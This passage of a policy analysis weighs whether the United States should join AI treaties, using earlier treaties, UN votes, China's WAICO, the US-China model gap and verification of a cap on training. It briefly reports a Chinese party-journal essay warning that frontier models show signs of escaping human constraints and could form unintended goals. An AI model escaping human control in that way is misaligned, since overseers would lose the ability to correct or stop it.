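| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Partly. Inspectors visit declared plants, but small secret stocks can escape them | Yes, through trade limits | No, not the inspections |

American companies supported the agreements that bound their rivals to the same rule or penalized countries that stayed out. The three agreements that opponents cite had no penalty for staying out. This pattern is only a reasonable guess, because there are just six cases and they differ in many other ways. The United States also lost sales under the missile regime, which it could legally have ignored, so an agreement can do harm without being legally binding.

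The comparison also depends on the kind of AI treaty. A treaty on common safety and testing standards would resemble the bribery and chemical-weapons conventions, because it would regulate how companies behave while leaving their main business alone. American developers already face some of those rules in Europe and in California, so extending them to foreign competitors could help in the way the bribery convention did. A cap on training would be a new restriction, since no American law limits the size of a model. It would also take more from the companies than DuPont lost, because DuPont gave up 2% of its sales, while OpenAI or Anthropic would give up its next model, which has no obvious substitute.

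AI also makes it harder to penalise countries that stay out of a treaty. The Montreal Protocol could restrict trade in refrigerators because they have to be shipped across borders, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Chips are physical and so offer more leverage, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. The rewards for cheating would also be greater. The Soviet Union got weapons from its secret programme and the Chinese foam makers got cheaper foam, while a secretly trained model could bring both military power and customers.

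Earlier treaties left more time to respond to a withdrawal or violation than an AI treaty might. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties, and a battleship took several years to build, so the United States had a chance to respond. Scientists needed about six years to notice the new CFC-11 emissions and trace them to eastern China, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. By comparison, six years before December 2026, the most capable language model the public could use was GPT-3.

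## Does staying outside protect American developers?

A country that refuses to join a treaty avoids the treaty's duties at home, but its companies still have to obey other countries' rules when they operate there. Some people therefore think refusal is self-defeating, because other governments will write the rules without the United States and American developers will have to meet them abroad anyway. They worry most about China, which would like the world to adopt rules that its own companies already satisfy.

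This argument is mainly about helping to write rules, which a government can do without being bound by them. The United States helped weaken the Framework Convention's duties on private companies and still hasn't ratified the treaty. That is probably the clearest case so far of American participation changing an international AI text, and it put no duty on any American developer.

### The American record at the UN and the G20

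In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 other countries backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. But under Donald Trump, the United States has voted against several UN texts on AI.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text does |
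|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Urges states to address the risks and opportunities, and sets up a three-day meeting |
| AI in nuclear command systems, First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Encourages states to study the dangers, and calls on nuclear powers to keep humans in control of the weapons |
| Scientific panel on AI, General Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Appoints 40 experts to review research on AI |
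| AI governance, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and supports the panel and a global dialogue |

None of these texts binds a company. They don't bind governments either, because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations.

The two military texts would not have burdened American developers. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later it joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting no, and said the text might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The three-day meeting in the text would not have controlled anything, so the United States was objecting to what the process might lead to.

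The vote on the scientific panel left the United States more isolated. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. When the Assembly moved to appoint the experts, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert. The panel summarises existing research, and its co-chairs decided not to recommend any policies in their first report.

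The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and others joined the United States in voting against the Russian-drafted text in November 2026, so the vote was not another case of the United States standing alone. This count comes from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took its figures from a UN press release. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Speaking for the EU, Ireland said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

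Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said negotiators had removed the most disputed passages before the vote, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Some governments had complained that the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov had an interest in making Russia look reasonable, but if his account is right, objectors improved the text by bargaining and could still vote against it. The version that passed still supports technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", a country's control over its own digital systems.

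American officials take the same position in other forums. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September he warned the UN Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). That month the US also prepared to ask the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The G20 can't compel anyone, but national regulators cite its language when they act at home (Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026)).

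The United States has withdrawn only partly. It sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, and it still discusses particular security threats with allies. Some of the companies it says it is protecting want it to do more. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Security Council meeting in September that governments should set common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

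### China's alternative

China has been moving in the opposite direction. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to development and national sovereignty. China also chairs, with Zambia, a UN group on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also wants to shape norms and institutions. Basu expects China to use its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to agree on positions with friendly governments and then take them to the UN.

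In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO, so Basu's judgement now needs qualifying. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

It isn't clear how much the signatures matter. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a private discussion of the summer's summits that Brookings, a think tank in Washington, held with experts from several countries. Speakers noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. The discussion was anonymous, so readers can't tell who held this view or how many agreed. Still, WAICO would presumably need more African members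 to write the rules for Africa's AI market.

Washington seems to take WAICO more seriously than those speakers did. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American-led statement on AI. Under the draft, countries could not combine membership of the American coalition with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with the coalition's. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when, or in what form, the State Department would send the letter. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the Reuters report and quotes Chinese commentators who predict that the demand will fail.

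The letter is risky because a government that buys Chinese network equipment and American cloud services may not want to choose between them, and could choose China if Washington forced it to. The draft also shows that the administration's alternative to a treaty is to organise a rival coalition, not simply to leave companies alone.

### The argument for taking part

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, make the fullest case that American absence will cost American companies money. Both are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so this isn't only an argument from people who like international institutions. They describe three ways in which Chinese rules could spread:

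- China can write technical standards. In 2025 it filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, many of them related to AI and the internet.
- It can make regional agreements. It has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and agreed with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to start an AI safety network.
- It can sell the rules along with the equipment. Wong and Fedasiuk think this matters most, because a government whose data centres come from Huawei and whose ministry takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations out of convenience.

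One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. If another country copied China's rules, Chinese companies would already comply, but in Wong and Fedasiuk's account, an American company would have to build a special model for that country, give up the market, or censor its ordinary product and take the blame at home.

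Chinese developers' experience with filters and registration would be useful in countries that copy China's system, but they would still have to adapt their products. Each government will want to suppress what embarrasses it, which may not be what embarrasses Beijing. Vietnam, a one-party state with strict censorship, banned the film *Barbie* in 2023 over a map that appeared to show China's claims in the South China Sea. Its censors would also object to a chatbot trained to defend those claims.

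*Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025), published in Lawfare, makes a broader case for engagement abroad. Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute who had moved to the AI company Scale AI, agrees with JD Vance that heavy regulation abroad harms American innovation but, unlike him, sees that harm as a reason for Americans to be there when officials write the rules. Knight wanted the government and companies to help draft the EU's code of practice, put more effort into the standards body ISO, and keep working with other countries' AI safety institutes.

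Neither article asks the United States to ratify a binding treaty. A reader could accept everything in both and still oppose one.

### Where could absence cost a sale?

A technical standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. World Trade Organization members have agreed to base their technical rules for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, so an international standard can become a condition of sale in a country such as Indonesia. That duty would cover a robot or a phone more clearly than a model sold over the internet, which is probably a service.

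But refusing a treaty doesn't take the United States out of the main standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, holds the American seat at ISO and runs the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. American companies send engineers to the committee's meetings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. The danger is greater at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments. Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition there.

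China's total of 505 proposals is not very informative by itself. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China is showing real skill or just maximising volume. American developers are affected by how many of the proposals become standards, and by whether any contain something they can't easily meet. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) warned in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that Washington could damage the standards system by overreacting to China's role in it.

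American developers could lose government contracts if the United States stays outside WAICO. A health ministry, for example, might buy only AI assistants certified by a laboratory in a member state, which could exclude an American product even if it were better. WAICO has no such certification scheme yet. The known cases of governments excluding an AI developer mostly involve Chinese companies. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 because of security fears, despite China's activity in standards bodies.

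A country can require any developer to register its model, store data locally or filter the model's answers before selling to the public. Wong and Fedasiuk give two main examples of how such rules can hurt companies. Google left the mainland Chinese search market in 2010 because of censorship there, and Apple and Meta have held back products in Europe because of EU law. Neither example involves Chinese rules spreading to another country. The EU wrote its law without China's help and would have done so regardless of what the US did at the UN.

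There seems to be no documented case of an American company losing an AI sale in a third country because the United States stayed out of an international body. This isn't strong evidence that it will never happen, because the United States turned against the UN process only in 2025 and WAICO is a few months old. A tender requiring a Chinese-backed certificate, or a national law copied from the Chinese standard on training data, would be much better evidence that staying out hurts American companies than a count of proposals.

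So far, the EU looks like the more important model for other countries. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra safety duties on AI models above a compute threshold, much as the EU's AI Act does. If American developers end up facing foreign rules in most of the world, those rules may well be based on the EU's. In that case, following Knight's advice to work on the EU's code would have been more useful than a vote at the UN.

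When companies choose Chinese models, price and access are simpler explanations than diplomacy, and participants in the Brookings discussion mentioned both. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. American participation at the UN would do little to make those models cheaper or guarantee access to them.

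### The case for staying out

Opponents of joining can reply that it makes bad rules look legitimate. A UN resolution gets most of its weight from the number and importance of the countries behind it. If the United States votes yes as a courtesy, other governments can call the text a consensus and cite it when they regulate American companies. A recorded no vote makes that harder. Objecting can also matter legally, because a state that has objected to a new rule of customary international law from the beginning is generally not bound by it.

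There is little risk that UN votes on AI will create legal duties for American developers. The United States led one AI resolution in 2024 and voted for another on military AI, and neither gave American companies new duties. Customary law grows out of what states do, usually over many years, and a vote to appoint 40 scientists adds very little. But if UN votes matter so little, supporters of US participation can't claim that the country's no votes have done American developers much harm.

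The administration also wants to shape global norms from outside, through technological superiority, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The theory is that if most of the world runs on American chips and models, other countries will find it inconvenient to write rules that exclude those products. The UN panel's report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, gives this some support, putting the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%.

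An older dispute shows the strength and the limits of this approach. In 2003 China ordered that wireless devices sold there use a Chinese security standard called WAPI, which foreign manufacturers could get only by working with Chinese companies. Intel said it would stop shipping its wireless chips to China, the American government objected, and China postponed the rule indefinitely. In 2006 ISO members rejected WAPI in favour of a rival standard that American companies supported. Intel's market position clearly helped, but so did the votes in ISO, which the United States could not have influenced from outside. Apple later added WAPI to the iPhones it sold in China because the Chinese market was too big to give up.

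A large market gives a government power over foreign companies even when it has few strong companies of its own. American firms' dominance in Europe was one of the reasons the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act. Technological superiority is therefore more likely to deter a small market like Laos from regulating American developers than it is to deter the EU or India. It also deters governments only if buyers trust that their supply will continue, which is harder when Washington can suddenly cut off a model.

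How much staying outside a treaty would hurt American developers depends on what the treaty gives its members. The Framework Convention has no trade penalty for outsiders, so staying out of it does American developers almost no harm. A testing treaty could hurt them more. If members accepted each other's certificates, an American developer might have to repeat its tests in a member country and wait for the result. If members also barred uncertified models, the developer could lose those markets altogether, much as American chemical makers feared they would if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

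A cap on training is the measure least likely to go ahead without the United States. The other parties would be limiting themselves while most of the world's largest AI supercomputers remained outside the agreement. They could refuse to buy American models trained above the cap, but that would mean giving up some of the best models available, and having to keep refusing as those models improved.

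## How long is the American lead, and how fast could a treaty erode it?

The harm a treaty could do to American developers depends partly on how far ahead they are. The best Chinese model that anyone can download performs about as well as the best American models on sale three months earlier. In cybersecurity, the gap looks more like six months. A treaty that delayed American developers by a week a year would barely reduce either lead. One that slowed their research by a quarter could erase three months of the lead in a year if Chinese developers kept up their current pace.

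### The gap in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the three-month figure from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. For a given open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day when a closed model on public sale scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

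A gap of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, or 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). We will know how far behind Chinese developers are today only when one of them reaches 368 points, the score of the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

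Comparisons of scores fluctuate even more. At its launch, Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, so in October the two countries looked nearly level. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

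Most other measures show a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several from a research group that combines many benchmarks into one general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the group's cybersecurity index. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?*, on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

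| Source | What the tests cover | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
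| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Private tests probably show a longer gap because developers can't prepare their models for them. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in training data, and a company that wants good headlines can tune its model for the test. If that is the reason, general indexes understate the gap to the extent that they rely on public tests.

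The estimates also depend on which models were available. Barry's best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet come out. Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 when the British institute tested it on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, four months before Kimi's launch. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap in hacking ability "has broadly held" since July.

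A lag of only a few months can mean a large difference in ability. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. American and British government testers examined its hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

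None of these figures directly measures the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. They compare open models with closed ones, and some Chinese developers, such as ByteDance, keep their best models closed. They also exclude models that are not on sale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected security teams. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that five months later GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but their five-month gap is close to the independent estimates. OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns, so it too has had a model that no public comparison includes.

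The American lead is longer if we count from the day a model works inside the company rather than from its release. But Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so the lead grows only by however much longer American companies hold theirs back. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the lead of American labs at six to nine months. That is plausible for hacking but rather high for general ability.

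The lead used to be longer. Open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI began selling it to software developers, according to benchmark scores in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in about seven months. Since then the gap has shown no clear trend towards zero. Epoch put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

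### The gap in computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch relies mainly on customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful.

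Customs records can miss where chips end up and who uses them. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a foreign data centre, and smuggled chips go undeclared. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz thinks smuggling could explain the difference (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). China's own factories can't yet make up for its shortage of chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

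Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. China would need years to build or buy that many chips, whereas a rival could copy a model or steal its weights almost overnight. This is a good reason not to treat the estimated three-month lead as the whole American advantage, though a treaty on research would affect that lead first.

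### A worked example

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Let L be the American lead in months, and suppose a treaty slows American progress by a share s. It slows the rival by a fraction c of that amount, so c is 0 if the treaty binds only Americans and 1 if it slows both sides equally.

Without the treaty, each side would make T months of progress in T months. With it, American developers make T(1 − s) and the rival makes T(1 − c·s). The new lead is the old one plus the American progress minus the rival's:

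L + T(1 − s) − T(1 − c·s) = L − T·s·(1 − c)

If American developers lead by three months and paperwork that binds only them slows their progress by 2%, the lead shrinks by 0.24 months, or about a week, over a year. Even 2% is probably too high, since The Future Society estimated compliance costs at under half a percent of the investment in a large model. A 25% slowdown that binds only Americans would eliminate the lead in a year. If the rival slowed half as much, 1.5 months would remain, and if it slowed equally, the lead would still be three months.

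By the same formula, a one-sided treaty would take time L/s to eliminate the lead. A seven-month lead, roughly the size estimated from the cybersecurity tests, would last more than twice as long as a three-month lead.

| Slowdown binding only Americans | Time to lose a 3-month lead | Time to lose a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | Almost 6 years |
| 25% | 1 year | 2 years and 4 months |
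| 50% | 6 months | 14 months |
| 100% (a complete stop) | 3 months | 7 months |

If the rival bears half the slowdown, all these times double.

Nobody has measured how much any proposed treaty would slow American developers (s), and how much it would slow China (c) depends on whether China would join and comply. But the effects of some rules are easier to estimate. A waiting period before release adds nothing to s if the company keeps training its next model in the meantime. A ceiling at today's American level is the worst case for the leader, because it stops American developers completely (s is 100%) but doesn't slow even a compliant rival (c is 0) until that rival catches up.

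### How followers learn from leaders

Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, which the formula ignores. One link is distillation, in which a developer sends a huge number of questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get such good answers independently. American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

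Followers also learn from seeing what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, and it did much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models. Other developers then knew the approach was worth investing in. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

If Chinese developers depend on American ones in these ways, a treaty that bound only Americans would slow China somewhat too, because there would be less to copy. In the formula, c would be above zero even if China never signed. A rival that could only copy would never overtake the leader, however much the treaty slowed the leader down.

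Chinese developers also invent techniques of their own, and Kyle Chan described several in written testimony for a congressional hearing. DeepSeek found a more efficient way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to each other, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot designed a model that can handle up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) with far less memory and computing. Companies that can do this would keep improving if American progress slowed, and would probably overtake American developers eventually if it stopped.

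American models have improved a great deal since 2025, and open models have stayed three or four months behind on Epoch's general index. This fairly steady gap is some evidence that followers depend on the leader, since copying would produce it. But the gap would also stay steady if both groups of researchers read the same papers and worked at about the same speed.

Copying also reduces the value of a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it by distilling models or stealing weights and trade secrets, and argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security. Better security could offset the ground lost to a modest slowdown, but only if the companies used the time for security, which a treaty about something else wouldn't require.

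### Chips and compounding progress

The formula also assumes that both countries would progress at the same speed without a treaty. An American advantage in compute should make American research faster, because a company with more chips can run more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American lab could then slow down by 47% and still keep pace.

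That estimate looks optimistic for now. A speed difference that large should widen the lead by more than five months a year, but the measured gap has not grown nearly that fast. Copying may make up for China's lack of chips, or American companies may use much of their extra compute to serve customers. Parrack expects the advantage to grow as AI does more of the research.

Changes in export controls could easily matter more than a treaty's paperwork. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that with Nvidia's older H200 chips, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50% more money. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation could instead leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If the lead grew from three months to nine, the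 one-sided 2% slowdown in the example would take 25 years to cancel the gain.

The effect of chip shortages may also change over time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips for one frontier training run, not as many as the United States. It judges that China had enough when the largest American runs used about 100,000 chips, but expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030 if the trend continues. A treaty that capped the size of training runs could therefore help China in a way the formula doesn't include, by keeping frontier runs small enough for a country with fewer chips.

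Progress may also compound, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend on Epoch's index, which may be an early sign of this, although Bogaart and colleagues note that it is one data point. Compounding doesn't necessarily change the lead in months. If a treaty slows every part of the work by 2%, American developers are still about a week behind schedule after a year. But each week makes a bigger difference in ability. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader's model 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead makes it 2.8 times as good. A slowdown that is tolerable today could therefore become dangerous within a few years, even if the treaty doesn't change.

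### Capability and sales

A company can lose customers while its models remain the best. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, and many tasks don't need the strongest model. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open ones sharply cut the cost of tasks that are already routine. Chinese developers also compete on things other than frontier capability, partly because they lack chips, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Even the American advantage in chips helps them sell, because data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

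American developers of open-weight models are already behind their Chinese competitors. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had reached a level that closed models passed 177 days earlier, which put it about three months behind Kimi. For companies like Amazon, L in the formula is therefore roughly minus three months, and a one-sided treaty would widen the Chinese lead.

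Delays before release matter much more for sales than for research. If a new American model is better than anything Chinese for three months, a three-week wait that binds only Americans uses up almost a quarter of the time its maker can charge extra for it. This gives opponents of a testing treaty a stronger argument than the tiny effect of paperwork on research does. Lost sales can also reduce capability later. American labs use their higher revenue to attract talented engineers, as Wang notes, and they need it to pay for chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which a company can't collect until it releases a model.

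A limit on research would have roughly the opposite effect. Parrack's proposal would restrict the compute that labs spend on developing new models but let them sell and use existing ones freely. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models caught up completely, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China. That advantage would help the country's economy and armed forces more than it would help a developer like Anthropic, whose customers could by then buy an equally good Chinese model for less.

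## Would China comply, and could anyone check?

Chinese officials say they want international rules for AI, but they haven't offered to let foreigners check how Chinese companies train their models. If the United States and China agreed today to cap the size of training runs, neither could be confident that the other was obeying. Researchers think that could change within a few years, at least for very large runs.

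### Does China want binding limits?

The strongest sign of official concern is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay by Qing Yuan in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The essay also supports a central role for the UN.

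In another hopeful sign, China published a new version of its AI safety framework in September 2026 that covers loss of control and malicious use. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society and now helps run AI Safety Connect, praised it in an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). A government that believes AI could escape control also has a selfish reason to want limits, because a runaway American model would endanger China too.

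Sceptics can point out that Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi doesn't call for slower development or mention inspections, and that it opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country. It also recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, none of which would restrict a frontier developer. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. And whatever China thinks about the danger, it may simply want rules that slow the front-runner, as Dodge and Hochberg suspect.

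The American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for one. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

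Each government sees the other as the obstacle. Trump says regulation would help China overtake the United States, and he told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Many people in China think calls for a slowdown are meant to protect the American lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave them some reason to think so when he asked in the same essay for cooperation with China and continued limits on its chip purchases. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Ashley Gold disagrees that the two governments are equally to blame, arguing in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump's position contrasts even with Xi Jinping's.

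China would probably join a treaty of general principles, and perhaps a treaty on testing that it had helped write. Nobody knows whether it would accept a verified cap on training, because Washington has never offered one. A cap would be especially hard for China to accept if it preserved the American advantage in chips.

Military uses are another difficulty. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees a shared interest in preventing AI accidents and terrorist attacks, but doubts that either country would give up using AI for cyberattacks or spying. Negotiators could exempt military data centres to get an agreement, but a military training run looks much like a civilian one, so each side would worry that the other was moving its largest runs onto army bases.

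### China's record under earlier agreements

China already allows foreign inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 it also became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But that agreement mostly covers China's nuclear dealings with other countries and doesn't open its weapons programme to inspectors.

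It has also broken promises or read them very narrowly:

- China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. A few years later a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium.
- In 2012 a World Trade Organization panel found that China discriminated against foreign payment-card companies. China changed its rules, but it did not approve Mastercard's venture to process domestic payments until 2023.
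- In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which was never a treaty.
- In 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea, although it belongs to the treaty that provided for the tribunal.

China seems to have complied best when outsiders could see what it was doing and it gave up little by complying. Its crackdown on illegal CFC-11 fits, since foreign scientists had measured the gas and the foam makers were not important to national power. A cap on frontier AI would require China to give up far more, so its compliance would depend much more on outsiders being able to check.

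China's leaders might also intend to comply with a treaty but fail to enforce it at home. Local officials want growth and prestige, and an AI company or a large data centre brings both. They have protected local interests from national rules before. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner. The national government had to send its own inspection teams into the provinces to get more honest results.

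Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that Chinese authorities backed away from stricter AI safety proposals, as some in China argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. They describe a similar retreat in the US Congress.

One-party rule makes some kinds of compliance easier, because Chinese leaders can halt a company's plans very quickly. In 2020, they stopped the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Local disobedience is therefore manageable if the leadership wants a treaty to work. It is much harder to deal with a leadership that has decided to cheat, and only outside checks can guard against that.

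### How to check a cap on training

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. To check compliance, according to Baker and colleagues, the parties must confirm both that each country has accurately described the computing work it declares and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work. Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would not detect a banned run at a hidden one in China or the United States.

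Several methods could help check compliance. The ratings here are rough judgements and apply to large AI data centres, not to phones, drones or small clusters.

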